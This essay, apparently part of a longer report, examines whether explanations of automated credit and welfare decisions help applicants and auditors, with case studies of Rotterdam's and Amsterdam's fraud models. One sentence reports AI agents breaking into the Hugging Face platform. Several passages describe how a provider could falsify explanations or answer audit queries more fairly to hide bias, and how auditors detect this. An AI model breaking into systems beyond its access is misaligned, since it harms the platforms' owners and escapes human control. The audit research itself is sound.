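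Even a perfect fit would not show that any decision was wrong. In one of the paper's counterexamples, a single feature x equals the true chance of repayment, the threshold is 50%, and the model's estimate in the upper half of the range is 2 − 2x. For someone at 0.6, LIME correctly shows that the estimate falls as x rises, though it should rise. But for x between 0.5 and 0.7, the estimate and the true chance are both above 50%, so every decision in that range is right.

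The counterfactual for the refused applicant is better evidence. The tree would have approved her if she had asked for 1,382, just 38 more. If a larger loan never improves the true odds, there are three possibilities:

| Correct decision at 1,344 | Correct decision at 1,382 | The model's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Refusing her |
| Refuse | Refuse | Approving the larger loan |
| Approve | Refuse | Both decisions |

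At least one decision is wrong, but she can't tell from the explanation whether it is hers. In the second row, fixing the model would mean refusing her both loans.

The tree was right about 68% of test cases. Since 70% of the people in the dataset were good risks, a lender that approved everybody would have been right slightly more often. That seems a better reason to doubt her refusal than either explanation.

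### Three stronger kinds of evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that they think can justify reversing a decision.

Suppose the lender trains ten models that differ only in choices such as the random seed, and they perform about equally well. Seven refuse the applicant and three approve her. If she should get the loan, seven are wrong, and if she should not, three are wrong. A model drawn at random from the ten therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. This minimum can never exceed 50%, however the models split.

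The 30% is the probability before anyone knows which model was drawn. If refusal is correct, only the three approvals are mistakes. The disagreement does show that her result depended on an arbitrary choice, which is a fair reason to review her case. Only the lender, or an auditor with the training data and code, could supply this evidence. They would have to choose the models without looking at her file, or the lender could pick ones that agree.

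Showing that a decision used wrong feature values requires the lender to disclose the data it holds and the applicant to prove the correct values, for example with a bank statement. If the model approves the corrected file, the applicant has a strong case. The theorem behind this assumes that the model decides correctly, which a lender that relies on the model can hardly dispute. Freiesleben and colleagues also want applicants to be able to run a limited number of altered files through the model to see whether a correction would change the result.

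**Overlooked evidence.** The applicant may know something relevant that the model never considered. For instance, a student accused of cheating could produce dated drafts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)* describes a lawsuit in which two tenants who pay part of their rent with housing vouchers sued a screening company, alleging that its scores kept them from getting homes and disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. If a tenant's score ignored her voucher, the voucher would be overlooked evidence. Usually only the applicant can supply such evidence, and she has to persuade a lender that has no model trained on it.

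Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that giving an ideal model more information does not increase its normatively wrong decisions, on average. This holds in general only for a decision threshold of 50%. Suppose a lender approves applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying, and 1,000 applicants each seem to have an 85% chance. The lender approves them all, and 150 default. New evidence then shows that 500 have a 95% chance and 500 have a 75% chance. The lender now refuses the second group, of whom 375 would have repaid, and 25 of the first group default, so wrong decisions rise from 150 to 400.

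A threshold of 80% makes sense if a default costs the lender four times as much as turning away a good borrower, and at that ratio the total cost still falls from 600 to 475. This is still a good argument for considering more evidence, but it rests on the cost of mistakes rather than their number. A lender should also allow for applicants' tendency to submit only evidence that helps them.

### Which data to check

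An explanation can still help an applicant find this evidence. Wachter and colleagues note that a company may hold tens of thousands of items about a person and need not tell her which ones mattered, so she is "forced to vet all of it". If a lender says it refused her because of low income, she can start by checking its record of her income. US senators made a similar argument in a 1976 report, quoted in a court opinion published by Justia. They wrote that when a lender had acted on wrong information, a statement of reasons gave the applicant "a chance to rectify the mistake".

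An explanation can lead an applicant to an error in her data only if it names the faulty item. In the scorecard example, a clerk mistyped the applicant's debts. A letter that gave income and debts as the reasons would lead her to the error. The closest counterfactual would not, because it mentions only income. She would check her income, find it correct, and probably give up.

Huang and Grote describe a similar case, in which a bank refuses a mortgage because of a wrong debt-to-income ratio. They conclude that confirming the whole record with the applicant is easier and more reliable for the bank. That is clearly right for 20 features, but someone checking tens of thousands of records would want both the file and an explanation that shows where to start.

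### Enough for a review

Much of the disagreement over explanations is about how strong the evidence must be. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should overturn a decision, while Huang and Grote ask what should trigger a review and require only a serious possibility of error. The applicant who would have been approved for 38 more meets that standard easily.

A counterfactual can be much stronger evidence when it changes a feature that the lender is not allowed to use. If the model would have approved the applicant had she been white and otherwise the same, she has grounds to complain about her refusal, regardless of which decision better predicts repayment. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set such ethical objections aside. Huang and Grote argue that she may rely on this counterfactual even if a smaller change, such as one more year of work experience, would also have reversed the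 decision.

A loan applicant may struggle to obtain a counterfactual that shows the decision was wrong, because a lender that chooses which one to provide can choose one that reveals no problem. Giving her every relevant counterfactual would take a lot of work. A model might favour white men without favouring white women or other men, so she would need to test combinations of features as well as single ones. With ten forbidden features and one alternative value for each, there are 1,023 ways to change at least one feature.

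She may also need specialist knowledge. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a man named Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that he is vegan. The pattern is reasonable, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. His diagnosis is overlooked evidence, and the explanation helps him see why it matters. Someone without his medical knowledge might miss the connection, so Huang and Grote suggest that case workers help people choose a limited number of their own queries.

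### A right to test the decision

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, turns this idea into a detailed legal proposal. For 30 days after an adverse decision, a person could submit up to 50 altered versions of her file to the same version of the model. If the organisation had not kept that version, the presumption would be in her favour. She would have grounds for appeal if a change that should be irrelevant did any of the following:

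- reversed the outcome
- moved her ranking by more than 15 percentile points
- moved it by more than 5 points when she was within 10 points of the threshold
- formed part of a pattern of at least three changes consistent with known discrimination.

In Stewart's example, an employer's model gives a 58-year-old engineer a score of 0.42, below the 0.60 she needs. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises her score to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference, but she would not automatically win.

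Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. People who obtained evidence about the system, such as its inputs or patterns in its outputs, won 101 of 109 resolved cases, while those who obtained none won 1 of 11. Detailed explanations made no visible difference, and all four people who had a detailed explanation but no other evidence lost.

As Stewart acknowledges, these figures can't show that access helps people win, because lawyers tend to take cases they can prove. One researcher did all the coding and, in borderline cases, counted people as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system. People with strong cases are more likely to be able to make such a claim.

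The proposed thresholds may also be too easy to reach. Stewart estimates that about 8% of changes would trigger a review even if the threshold were 20 percentile points. If the changes were independent, someone who tried 50 would have a 98% chance of finding at least one that triggers a review. A regulator might therefore need to demand stronger evidence from people who try many changes.

A single well-chosen test can be enough to show that a decision was wrong. A woman over 55 applied to the tutoring company iTutorGroup and was automatically rejected, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*. She applied again with a later birth date and got an interview. Legal Dive reports that the rest of her application was identical, and that the company denied the allegations. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023. The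 alleged fault was a fixed age limit, which is much easier to find than a small effect in a trained model.

An organisation could also cheat by giving fairer answers on the testing system than it gives to real applicants. Stewart proposes unannounced tests by regulators and penalties for treating test files differently. The woman who reapplied to iTutorGroup didn't face this problem, because the company couldn't have known that her second application was a test.

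## Whether explanations make an audit cheaper

Stewart's proposal would let a refused applicant submit 50 altered files. Professional auditors may be able to submit more, but they have limits too. Researchers disagree about whether auditors should spend any effort on the provider's explanations. Bordt and colleagues would ignore the explanations, while Yadav and colleagues show that true ones can cut an audit from hundreds of queries to a handful.

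### The argument for ignoring explanations

An auditor can check whether a lender's explanations reflect its model only by submitting cases and comparing the decisions with the explanations. The same access lets the auditor test for discrimination directly, by submitting a set of files and measuring how often the model approves men and women. The explanations are worse evidence because the lender has no incentive to choose ones that reveal discrimination. Bordt and colleagues conclude that "once we have querying access, the explanations are useless".

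They criticize explanations that the provider supplies. They accept that an auditor's own tests may look a lot like an explanation method, but they care that the auditor designs and runs the tests. They also leave open which legal questions an auditor can settle with queries alone.

The argument is weaker for a group that can only pool its letters. Bordt and colleagues treat this pooling as a slightly more limited version of query access. If a letter contains a counterfactual, the group learns the decision on a file that nobody submitted, although it has to trust the lender's report of that decision.

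The argument also doesn't consider cost. Testing the model directly might take far more queries than reading an honest explanation.

### What a truthful provider can save

In the protocol that Yadav and colleagues study, the provider and the auditor agree on an explanation method in advance. The auditor knows what type of model the provider uses, such as a linear one, but not its parameters, and must determine whether a given feature affects the model's decisions. The auditor must always answer "no" if the feature never changes a decision. If it changes the decision in more than a share ε of pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature, the auditor must answer "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ. If the share is between zero and ε, either answer is acceptable.

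For a linear model, one counterfactual is enough to show the relative weights of the features. Suppose a model has three features with weights of 2, 0 and 1 and approves anyone who scores at least 14. An applicant with the values (1, 4, 2) scores 4, so the model rejects her. Her counterfactual, the closest approved file by straight-line distance, is (5, 4, 4). The changes are 4, 0 and 2, in the same proportions as the weights, because the shortest route to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle. The auditor can conclude that the model uses the third feature and ignores the second.

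This works only for some ways of measuring distance. If the lender instead adds up the changes, as Wachter and colleagues suggest doing after scaling them, the closest file is (6, 4, 2). The total change is 5 rather than 6, and the third feature stays the same even though the model uses it. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) that with distances of this kind, p + 1 well-chosen counterfactuals are enough to recover a linear model with p features, so 21 are enough for 20 features. The one-query theorem also assumes that every feature varies continuously. If the file records sex as 0 or 1, the closest valid file may leave it unchanged whatever its weight.

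Explanations also save fewer queries than they appear to, because linear models are easy to test directly. For the scorecard applicant who earns £30,000, the auditor confirms that the lender would approve her on £80,000, then keeps halving the range until she is refused on £39,999 and approved on £40,000. This takes 17 queries. The auditor then changes the recorded sex on both files. If this adds at least 0.003 points to her score or subtracts any, one of the two decisions reverses. The audit takes 19 queries without an explanation and one with a truthful counterfactual.

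Anchors may not reduce the number of queries an audit needs. Suppose a linear model approves anyone with a score above zero and has no constant term. If it refuses a file, it also refuses the same file with every number doubled, because the score doubles and stays negative. A provider could truthfully send an anchor that covers only such multiples, and the auditor would learn nothing new. The number of queries then grows roughly as d log(1/ε) for d features, about the same as without explanations. More typical anchors helped in experiments by Yadav and colleagues (2022, revised 2023). On the Adult census data, an auditor with box-shaped anchors estimated the weights more accurately with less than half as many queries.

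For decision trees, the explanation is the path, the list of tests that the tree applied to the case. If the suspect feature is on the path, the auditor stops and answers "yes". If not, the auditor changes one value so that the case goes down another branch, and tries again. Yadav and colleagues ran this 1,000 times for each tree and compared it with testing random pairs:

| Dataset and feature | Depth of tree | Nodes | Average queries with paths | Average queries at random |
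|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 12 | 552 | 9 | 299 |
| Credit card defaults, sex | 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover, type of wilderness area | 15 | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

Random testing took an average of 905 queries where the feature rarely mattered. If each pair takes two queries, this implies that sex changed the decision in only about one pair in 450, or one in 900 if the 905 counts pairs. Using paths therefore saves the most queries when the effect is small, and it saved only seven on the forest data.

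Every tree in the experiment used the suspect feature. To establish that a tree does not use it, the auditor must see every test in the tree, which can take about as many queries as the tree has nodes. A tree can also test the applicant's sex and lead to refusal either way, so finding sex on a path does not prove that it ever changes a decision. The auditor should confirm the finding with an incoherent pair.

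### What distrust costs

All these reductions in the number of queries depend on the provider telling the truth. If its decisions are genuine but its explanations may be false, the auditor can use additional queries to check the explanations.

To check an anchor, the auditor samples n cases that it covers and measures the share that receive the stated decision. If τ is the anchor's true precision and τ̂ the measured one, Hoeffding's inequality gives

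Pr( |τ̂ − τ| ≥ Δ ) ≤ 2 exp(−2Δ²n)

For a margin Δ of 0.05 and 95% confidence, n is 738. Testing random pairs for a feature that changes a share ε of decisions takes about (1/ε) ln(1/δ) pairs, where δ is the chance of missing it:

| Task, at 95% confidence | Margin or effect of 5% | Margin or effect of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Check the precision of one anchor | 738 queries | 18,445 queries |
| Find a feature that changes decisions | 60 pairs (120 queries) | 300 pairs (600 queries) |

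Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend testing without explanations when the provider is likely to lie.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to anchors. If the provider claims that an anchor has no exceptions, one counterexample refutes the claim. When 5% of the covered cases are exceptions, 59 samples have a 95% chance of including one. But the auditor still can't learn from a true anchor whether the feature matters elsewhere, so the recommendation seems right.

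A provider that gives a counterfactual claims that the changed file gets a different decision and that no closer file does. The auditor can check the first claim with one query, but the second is much harder to check. Suppose the lender with weights 2, 0 and 1 wants to hide the third feature, and presents (6, 4, 2) as the closest approved file by straight-line distance. The model approves that file, but it also approves (5, 4, 4), which is closer, at a distance of 4.47 instead of 5. Yadav and colleagues suggest sampling files within the claimed distance and looking for approvals. Here the model would approve only 0.8% of them, so the auditor would need about 370 samples for a 95% chance of finding one. If the model had another 17 features that it ignored, the approved share would fall to about one in 230 million.

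The auditor can catch this lender with less work. The file the lender sent scores exactly 14, so the auditor can lower the third feature from 2 to 1.9 and the approval will change to a refusal. Comparing the two decisions proves that the model uses the third feature, and this proof doesn't depend on the false explanation.

An auditor who ignores explanations can still be misled by false decisions. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) measures how much unfairness a platform could conceal by altering its answers without crossing the auditor's threshold for detecting manipulation. For models that recognise smiles in photographs, the concealable unfairness fell to zero as the auditor made more queries. In the other cases shown alongside it, some unfairness could still be hidden even after many queries.

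### Random forests and more flexible models

Counterfactuals can also help with more complicated models. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) shows how to reconstruct a decision tree or a random forest exactly. Each query returns the counterfactual closest to the centre of a region. The method then splits the region at that point and repeats until no region contains a counterfactual. In the paper's experiments on single trees, this took orders of magnitude fewer queries than the previous exact method. For random forests, the number of queries grew more slowly than the number of nodes.

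Yadav and colleagues prove that anyone who can learn a model exactly in some number of queries can also audit it in that number. An auditor who has reconstructed a forest could therefore check, without further queries, any property that depends only on the forest's decisions. But reconstructing a tree with ten thresholds on each of five features can take about 322,000 queries in the worst case, according to the formula in Khouna and colleagues' paper. The provider would also have to say whether any file within a given region would get a different decision, which refusal letters don't cover.

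Khouna and colleagues present their method as an attack, because it copies a model that the provider may want to keep secret. The auditor needs fewer queries because each answer reveals so much of the model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* suggests a compromise in which the auditor chooses from a pool of cases that the provider has prepared to reveal little about the model. This protects trade secrets, but a dishonest provider could leave out the cases most likely to expose it.

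*Fairness Auditing* (2026) cites a proof that, for very flexible models, no strategy for choosing cases in a black-box fairness audit can beat uniform random sampling in the worst case. A strategy can still save queries on particular models. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) tries to do this for language models with BAFA, a method that uses the scores returned so far to choose which texts to submit next. BAFA needs no explanations.

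The proof does not rule out explanations reducing the work of an audit, but the largest reductions in *XAudit* came from knowing the type of model. One counterfactual reveals the direction of a linear model's boundary everywhere, but a neural network's boundary can bend just beyond the case the auditor asked about.

### Which explanations a regulator should demand

A regulator can also choose the explanation. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) studies a regulator who can't fully understand a complicated credit model and sees only a summary of it, a linear regression of the model's scores on a few features. The regulator can either require lenders to use models simple enough to understand completely, or allow complicated models and set the coefficients that the summary must show.

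When the regulator and the lender want different scores for the same applicants, Blattner and colleagues prove that the second policy is better for the regulator if and only if

error in summarising (f − f\*) < error in summarising f\*

where f is the lender's ideal model, f\* is the regulator's, and the errors are mean squared errors. In words, the regulator should allow complicated models when its disagreement with the lender is easier to summarise than the model it would like to see.

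A second theorem shows that the regulator does better when the summary uses the features that best capture the disagreement. If the regulator is worried about a racial gap, these are the features that best predict race, even if they predict repayment poorly. Explanation methods usually pick the features that account for most of the model's behaviour instead.

They tested this on about 300,000 American credit files from people who opened a credit card in 2012, with 518 features per file and five in each summary. The lender approved anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%. These are the results from the 2023 version of the paper:

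| Rule for the lender | Approval gap between majority and minority applicants | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4.5 points | 0.093 |
| Must use a simple model with five features | 1.8 points | 0.110 |
| Complicated model, general summary | 0.9 points | 0.103 |
| Complicated model, summary targeted at the gap | About 0 | 0.103 |

Under the general summary, for example, the regulator lowered the coefficient on the share of accounts ever in arrears from 0.256 to 0.143, which reduced the predicted risk of default for people with more late payments.

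Targeting mattered less in a second test, where the regulator cared only about accuracy in downturns. The error in downturns fell from 0.178 to 0.156 with either summary, while the error in normal times rose from 0.093 to at least 0.123.

Bordt and colleagues could accept this regulator's use of explanations, because the regulator chooses the features and can calculate the summary from the model's scores. If it knew each applicant's race, it could measure the approval gap directly. The targeted summary is useful because the regulator can choose the features and coefficients once, on data that include race, and then apply them to lenders that don't record it.

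The lender in the study wants accurate predictions and does not want to discriminate. A lender that wanted to discriminate could make the five coefficients acceptable to the regulator and move the disparity into the other 513 features. The regulator would then need to test the approvals directly.

### Equal approval rates with different reasons

Attributions can also reveal differences that don't appear in approval rates. Suppose women get most of their points from savings and men get most of theirs from income, but both groups have the same distribution of total points. The lender approves both groups at the same rate, even though their SHAP values differ.

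In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) turn this into a test. They train a second model, the inspector, to predict each person's group from the SHAP values alone. If the values have the same distribution in both groups, the inspector's AUC is 0.5, no better than chance. Groups with the same distribution of SHAP values also have the same distribution of scores, because the values add up to the score. The reverse does not hold, as the example with savings and income shows.

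Mougan and colleagues call a difference in SHAP values unequal treatment, which is debatable, since the lender in the example applies one formula to everybody. But their test did avoid a false alarm in a simulation where one feature differed between the groups but was unrelated to the outcome the model predicted. An inspector trained on the applicants' raw data raised the false alarm, while one trained on SHAP values did not. On US income data, inspectors distinguished racial groups better from SHAP values than from predictions, and education contributed heavily to the difference between groups.

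The inspector in these experiments was a logistic regression, which can miss some differences between groups. Suppose one feature determines the score, and half of each group scores above average and half below, by 1 point in the first group and 2 points in the second. With a pass mark 1.5 points above average, the lender approves nobody in the first group and half of the second. The SHAP values average zero in both groups, so a logistic regression could do no better than chance at telling them apart. A simple comparison of approval rates would reveal the gap.

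This test gives the auditor more information than approval rates do, but it isn't cheaper, because it needs SHAP values for a large sample of people. A provider that supplies these values could falsify them, and an auditor who calculates them by querying the model will usually need many queries per person.

### When the savings are worth having

Yadav and colleagues' results apply best where the provider has no reason to lie, such as when a bank's own validators check a decision tree. They could also apply if a trusted third party held the model and answered the auditor's queries, as Yadav and colleagues suggest. The auditor must know the type of model, and the savings matter most when queries are scarce and the suspected effect is rare. With 50 queries, an auditor can test 25 random pairs, which gives a 72% chance of catching a feature that changes 5% of decisions, but only a 5% chance if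 it changes 0.2%. By following the paths, an auditor would find gender in the Adult tree after nine queries on average.

Bordt and colleagues are right about a lender that has something to hide, at least if the auditor can submit a few thousand files. Such an auditor can make 905 queries, and making 850 fewer is not a good enough reason to rely on the lender's word.

An auditor who isn't sure which situation applies can use a few queries to follow up the explanations and the rest to test random pairs. If an explanation leads to an incoherent pair, the finding holds even if the explanation was false. If following up the explanations reveals no incoherent pairs, the auditor should use only the random pairs to estimate how large an effect could have gone unnoticed.

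## Audits with access to the model, the data and the code

An auditor who tests random pairs and finds no effect can say how large an undetected effect could be, but can't rule one out. Casper and colleagues make the general point that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a hidden model without further assumptions. With the model file, the auditor may be able to rule out an effect. If a lender's model consists of a thousand decision trees, a short program can list every feature the trees test. If sex is not on the list, the model ignores it for every possible applicant.

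"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" also argues for "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. Much of its evidence on looking inside models comes from neural networks, including language models, where auditors can use gradients to search for failures. Tree-based credit models have no useful gradients, so auditors of these models may learn more from the data and records.

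### What each kind of access adds

An auditor who has the model file can run unlimited tests in private. This prevents the provider from recognising the test cases and answering them more fairly, which it could do if the auditor had to query the provider's system. The auditor can also calculate SHAP values with their own reference dataset, so the provider can't choose the comparison group that gives the most convenient explanation.

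Goyal and colleagues measured how much access to a model's internals helps to catch false answers. They trained detectors to notice when a provider had passed off a small neural network's response to one case as its response to another. Detectors that saw only decisions did no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.50, however many queries they had. Adding the raw score raised the average AUC by 0.08, adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06, and adding the first hidden layer raised it by another 0.05, to only about 0.69. An auditor who has the model file doesn't need a detector, because they can run the case and compare the answers.

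However, the model in the file may not be the one the lender used to make decisions about customers. Cen and Alur see an advantage in queries because the answers show how the system would behave in practice. Logs can connect the file to past decisions if they record the model version, the inputs, the score and any change by staff. The auditor can then rerun the inputs and check that the score matches. The code also shows how the lender produced its explanations, including the random seed and reference dataset. Internal documents may show that the lender knew about a problem, which an auditor could never establish from decisions alone.

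An explanation can describe a model perfectly even if the model learned from bad records. An auditor with the training data can count the people in each group, compare a sample of labels with the original documents, and measure how well the permitted features together predict sex or ethnicity.

An auditor with the data and the training code can also retrain the model with different random seeds to see which refusals depended on the arbitrary choice of seed. The repeated-run check cannot detect this dependence because it regenerates the explanation without changing the model.

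With outcome data, auditors can check whether the predictions were right, and for whom, which no check on explanations can establish. But lenders' outcome data have a large gap, because a lender rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud, and each year it investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the materials for an audit. The city released the source code, a list of the model's inputs and their importance, its own performance tests and eventually the model file. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts instead, but the web page behind the charts contained the data.

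The model had 315 inputs and 500 decision trees. For each input, the reporters first compared how often people with and without that characteristic scored in the top 10%. They then made copies of the whole dataset that differed only in that characteristic, and scored each copy. For sex, they made everyone a man in one copy and a woman in the other. This applies the search for incoherent pairs to every person in the data instead of a sample.

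The code helped the reporters avoid impossible cases. For instance, someone with two children must also count as a parent, so they had to change both inputs together. They found more than 130 such rules in the code and data.

| Characteristic | Comparing real groups | Changing only this characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women's average score 0.01 higher | Women's average score almost 0.02 higher |
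| Parenthood | Parents overrepresented among high scores by a factor of almost 1.7 | Overrepresented by a factor of 1.09 with one child |
| Dutch language requirement | People who had not passed flagged almost twice as often | Flagged more than 1.5 times as often |

The two tests measure different effects. The model penalised women for being women, but other characteristics partly offset this, so comparing real men and women understated the effect. Most of the disadvantage for parents came from characteristics that tend to accompany parenthood, so an auditor who changed only parenthood would have missed that part.

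The training data were also unrepresentative. According to PS News (2023), the model learned from 12,707 past investigations. Only 52 of the people in the data were under 27, whereas a representative sample would have had about 880, yet age was the model's most important input. About half the training cases were labelled as wrongdoing, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients, and the label did not separate fraud from honest mistakes.

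The city's list of important inputs was the closest thing to an explanation. Age came first, with nearly three times the influence of the next input. The list was useful but incomplete, because about 20 inputs concerned language and their influence was probably split among them. When the reporters changed the Dutch proficiency inputs together, the model flagged people with poor Dutch about 2.22 times as often as people with good Dutch. Interviews with people who had gone through fraud investigations also helped the reporters decide which combinations to test.

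Rotterdam withheld the fraud labels, so the reporters could not check whether the model was wrong more often about some groups than others. The source code contained a script for testing whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which mostly adds up a separate effect for each feature, so staff can see what each one contributed. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 features, which did not include sex, nationality or age.

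Lighthouse Reports had the code and the model but could not legally receive individual records. It therefore designed tests that the city ran on its own computers, returning counts of right and wrong flags for different groups. These are the results for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
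| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. Amsterdam chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

Every row except the first depends on staff having correctly judged which applications needed investigation. The counts imply that staff judged 60% of non-Dutch applications and 47% of Dutch ones to need it. If staff were harsher on non-Dutch applicants, some wrong flags would count as correct, and the table would understate the bias.

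The city then reweighted the training data, which removed most of the gap between nationalities in tests. Before the pilot, it stated in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the algorithm showed which data had led to a flag, and that it treated groups more equally than staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. The bias reversed, with Smart Check now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more applications than staff had, but wasn't noticeably better at finding the ones with problems. The city abandoned it that November.

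None of these findings came from explanations. Staff could see how Smart Check used all 15 features, but they needed outcomes for each group to find out whom it wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports also found that parents were more likely to be wrongly flagged, a disparity the city had not checked for.

The reporters had to trust the city not to return invented numbers, and they saw no sign that it had. When the city reran its own analysis, it could not reproduce the original split between training and test data. Better records would have let the reporters trace the differences.

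### Models that need no separate explanation

Smart Check followed the advice in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), given five years before the pilot. Rudin argues that organisations should make high-stakes decisions with models simple enough to understand directly, instead of explaining complicated ones afterwards. A separate explanation of a complicated model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere could replace it. This is a good argument against a simplified account of a whole model, but it doesn't rule out an anchor that is exactly right about a small region.

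Rudin also disputes that simple models are less accurate, at least for tabular data with meaningful features. The American risk-assessment tool COMPAS uses more than 130 factors to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules based on age, sex and past offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. Typing errors are also more likely on a long form. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

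Rudin considers two laws. The stronger would ban black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. Rudin concedes that simple models can take more computing and expertise to build, and that companies that charge per prediction could lose their profits if they had to reveal the model. The 2024 paper *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* strengthens the case for interpretable models by arguing that problems with noisy outcomes tend to have many equally good models, some of them simple. It recommends interpretable models by default for many high-stakes decisions.

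Simple models can still be somewhat less accurate, as the five-feature credit models were in the study by Blattner and colleagues. Suppose a lender's black box has an AUC of 0.92 and its best interpretable model has 0.90. In 1,000 random pairs of one good and one bad borrower, the black box would rank about 20 more pairs correctly. A large lender might care about that, and under Rudin's weaker proposal it would have to publish and defend the difference.

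Some critics think explanations of complicated models are worth keeping, but as a source of hypotheses. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that people should test any hypotheses that local explanations suggest about a model. DeGrave and colleagues did this with their X-ray models.

An auditor of an interpretable model does not need thousands of records to check that the explanation matches the model, because they are the same thing. But Smart Check shows that bad labels, proxies and changes in the population remain problems. A simple model can also be secret. Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably be interpretable if its owner published it.

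### Secrecy, privacy, cost and scarce auditors

Providers often object that deeper audits would expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of protection. Auditors can run their tests on the provider's servers without being able to copy the model. They can work on site in a secure room, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Contracts and professional rules can also set penalties for leaks, as in financial auditing.

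Not every auditor needs full access. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes that general auditors read policies and records while technical evaluators examine the model in a room with no outside network connection. It cites the Federal Reserve's restrictions on confidential supervisory information as a precedent. Diakopoulos likewise argues that access should match an audit's scope.

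*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends secure environments for the most sensitive material. It mentions trials with the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute of hardware that protects both sides' secrets, but these have so far covered only small systems that were not in commercial use. A credit model of a thousand trees is also small, so lenders may be easier to audit this way than AI companies. Courts and data protection authorities can already receive secret material, and cryptography lets a provider prove some facts about a model without revealing it.

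Secure access can still be too narrow. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers afterwards spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues point out that the researchers could address only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

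Privacy is a stronger objection when an audit needs records about individuals. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of models that predict reoffending and public health insurance coverage to find out which privacy protections mislead auditors. Adding random noise to tables of right and wrong predictions rarely misled them, even with 1,000 records, unless the noise was very strong. Synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the real ones, understated every real disparity, and one method of generating it made every model look fair.

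Lighthouse Reports had a similar problem in Rotterdam. The model flagged women more often than men in the real data, but flagged men slightly more often in a synthetic copy.

Small samples could also reverse the apparent gap between two groups. In a simulation with a true gap of 7 percentage points, this happened in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 records and 25% of samples of 500. A lender worried about privacy could therefore offer noisy tables for a first check, then give auditors secure access to real records if the tables suggest a problem.

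The time and money that deeper audits require are harder to judge from these cases. The Rotterdam audit was slow mainly because the reporters had to negotiate for access, and a legal right to access could shorten that process. Amsterdam spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. Deloitte was among the organisations that approved the project, but the pilot revealed problems that this approval had not prevented.

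Zaccour and colleagues note that regulators may have the legal power to audit algorithms but lack the resources. Deeper access can save auditors some time, since reading a list of features is quicker than testing for each one with queries. But most of the saving would have to come from screening every provider with tests that need few resources and reserving more demanding tests for those with worrying results.

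### An audit plan for the credit model

Suppose a supervisor audits a lender that has replaced its scorecard with a model of 1,000 trees. The model uses the same 20 features as the scorecard, and the lender used it to decide 80,000 applications last year, half of them from women. The supervisor has the model file, code, logs, training data and repayment records, and writes down the pass marks before seeing any results. The first three tests need little beyond computing time, so the supervisor could run them on every lender. The results here are invented.

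1. Match the file to the decisions. The auditor reruns all 80,000 logged applications. Because the lender could have altered the log, the auditor also compares it with 300 decision letters obtained directly from randomly chosen applicants. If all 300 agree, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the log's entries are wrong. Unexplained mismatches would justify stopping the audit until the lender produces the right model, since every later test depends on it.

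2. Compare approval rates. The lender approves 60% of men and 50% of women, a gap of 10 percentage points with a margin of error of 0.7. The ratio of 0.83 is just above the 0.8 threshold of the 80 percent rule. This would not prove discrimination, but it would justify a search for the features behind the gap.

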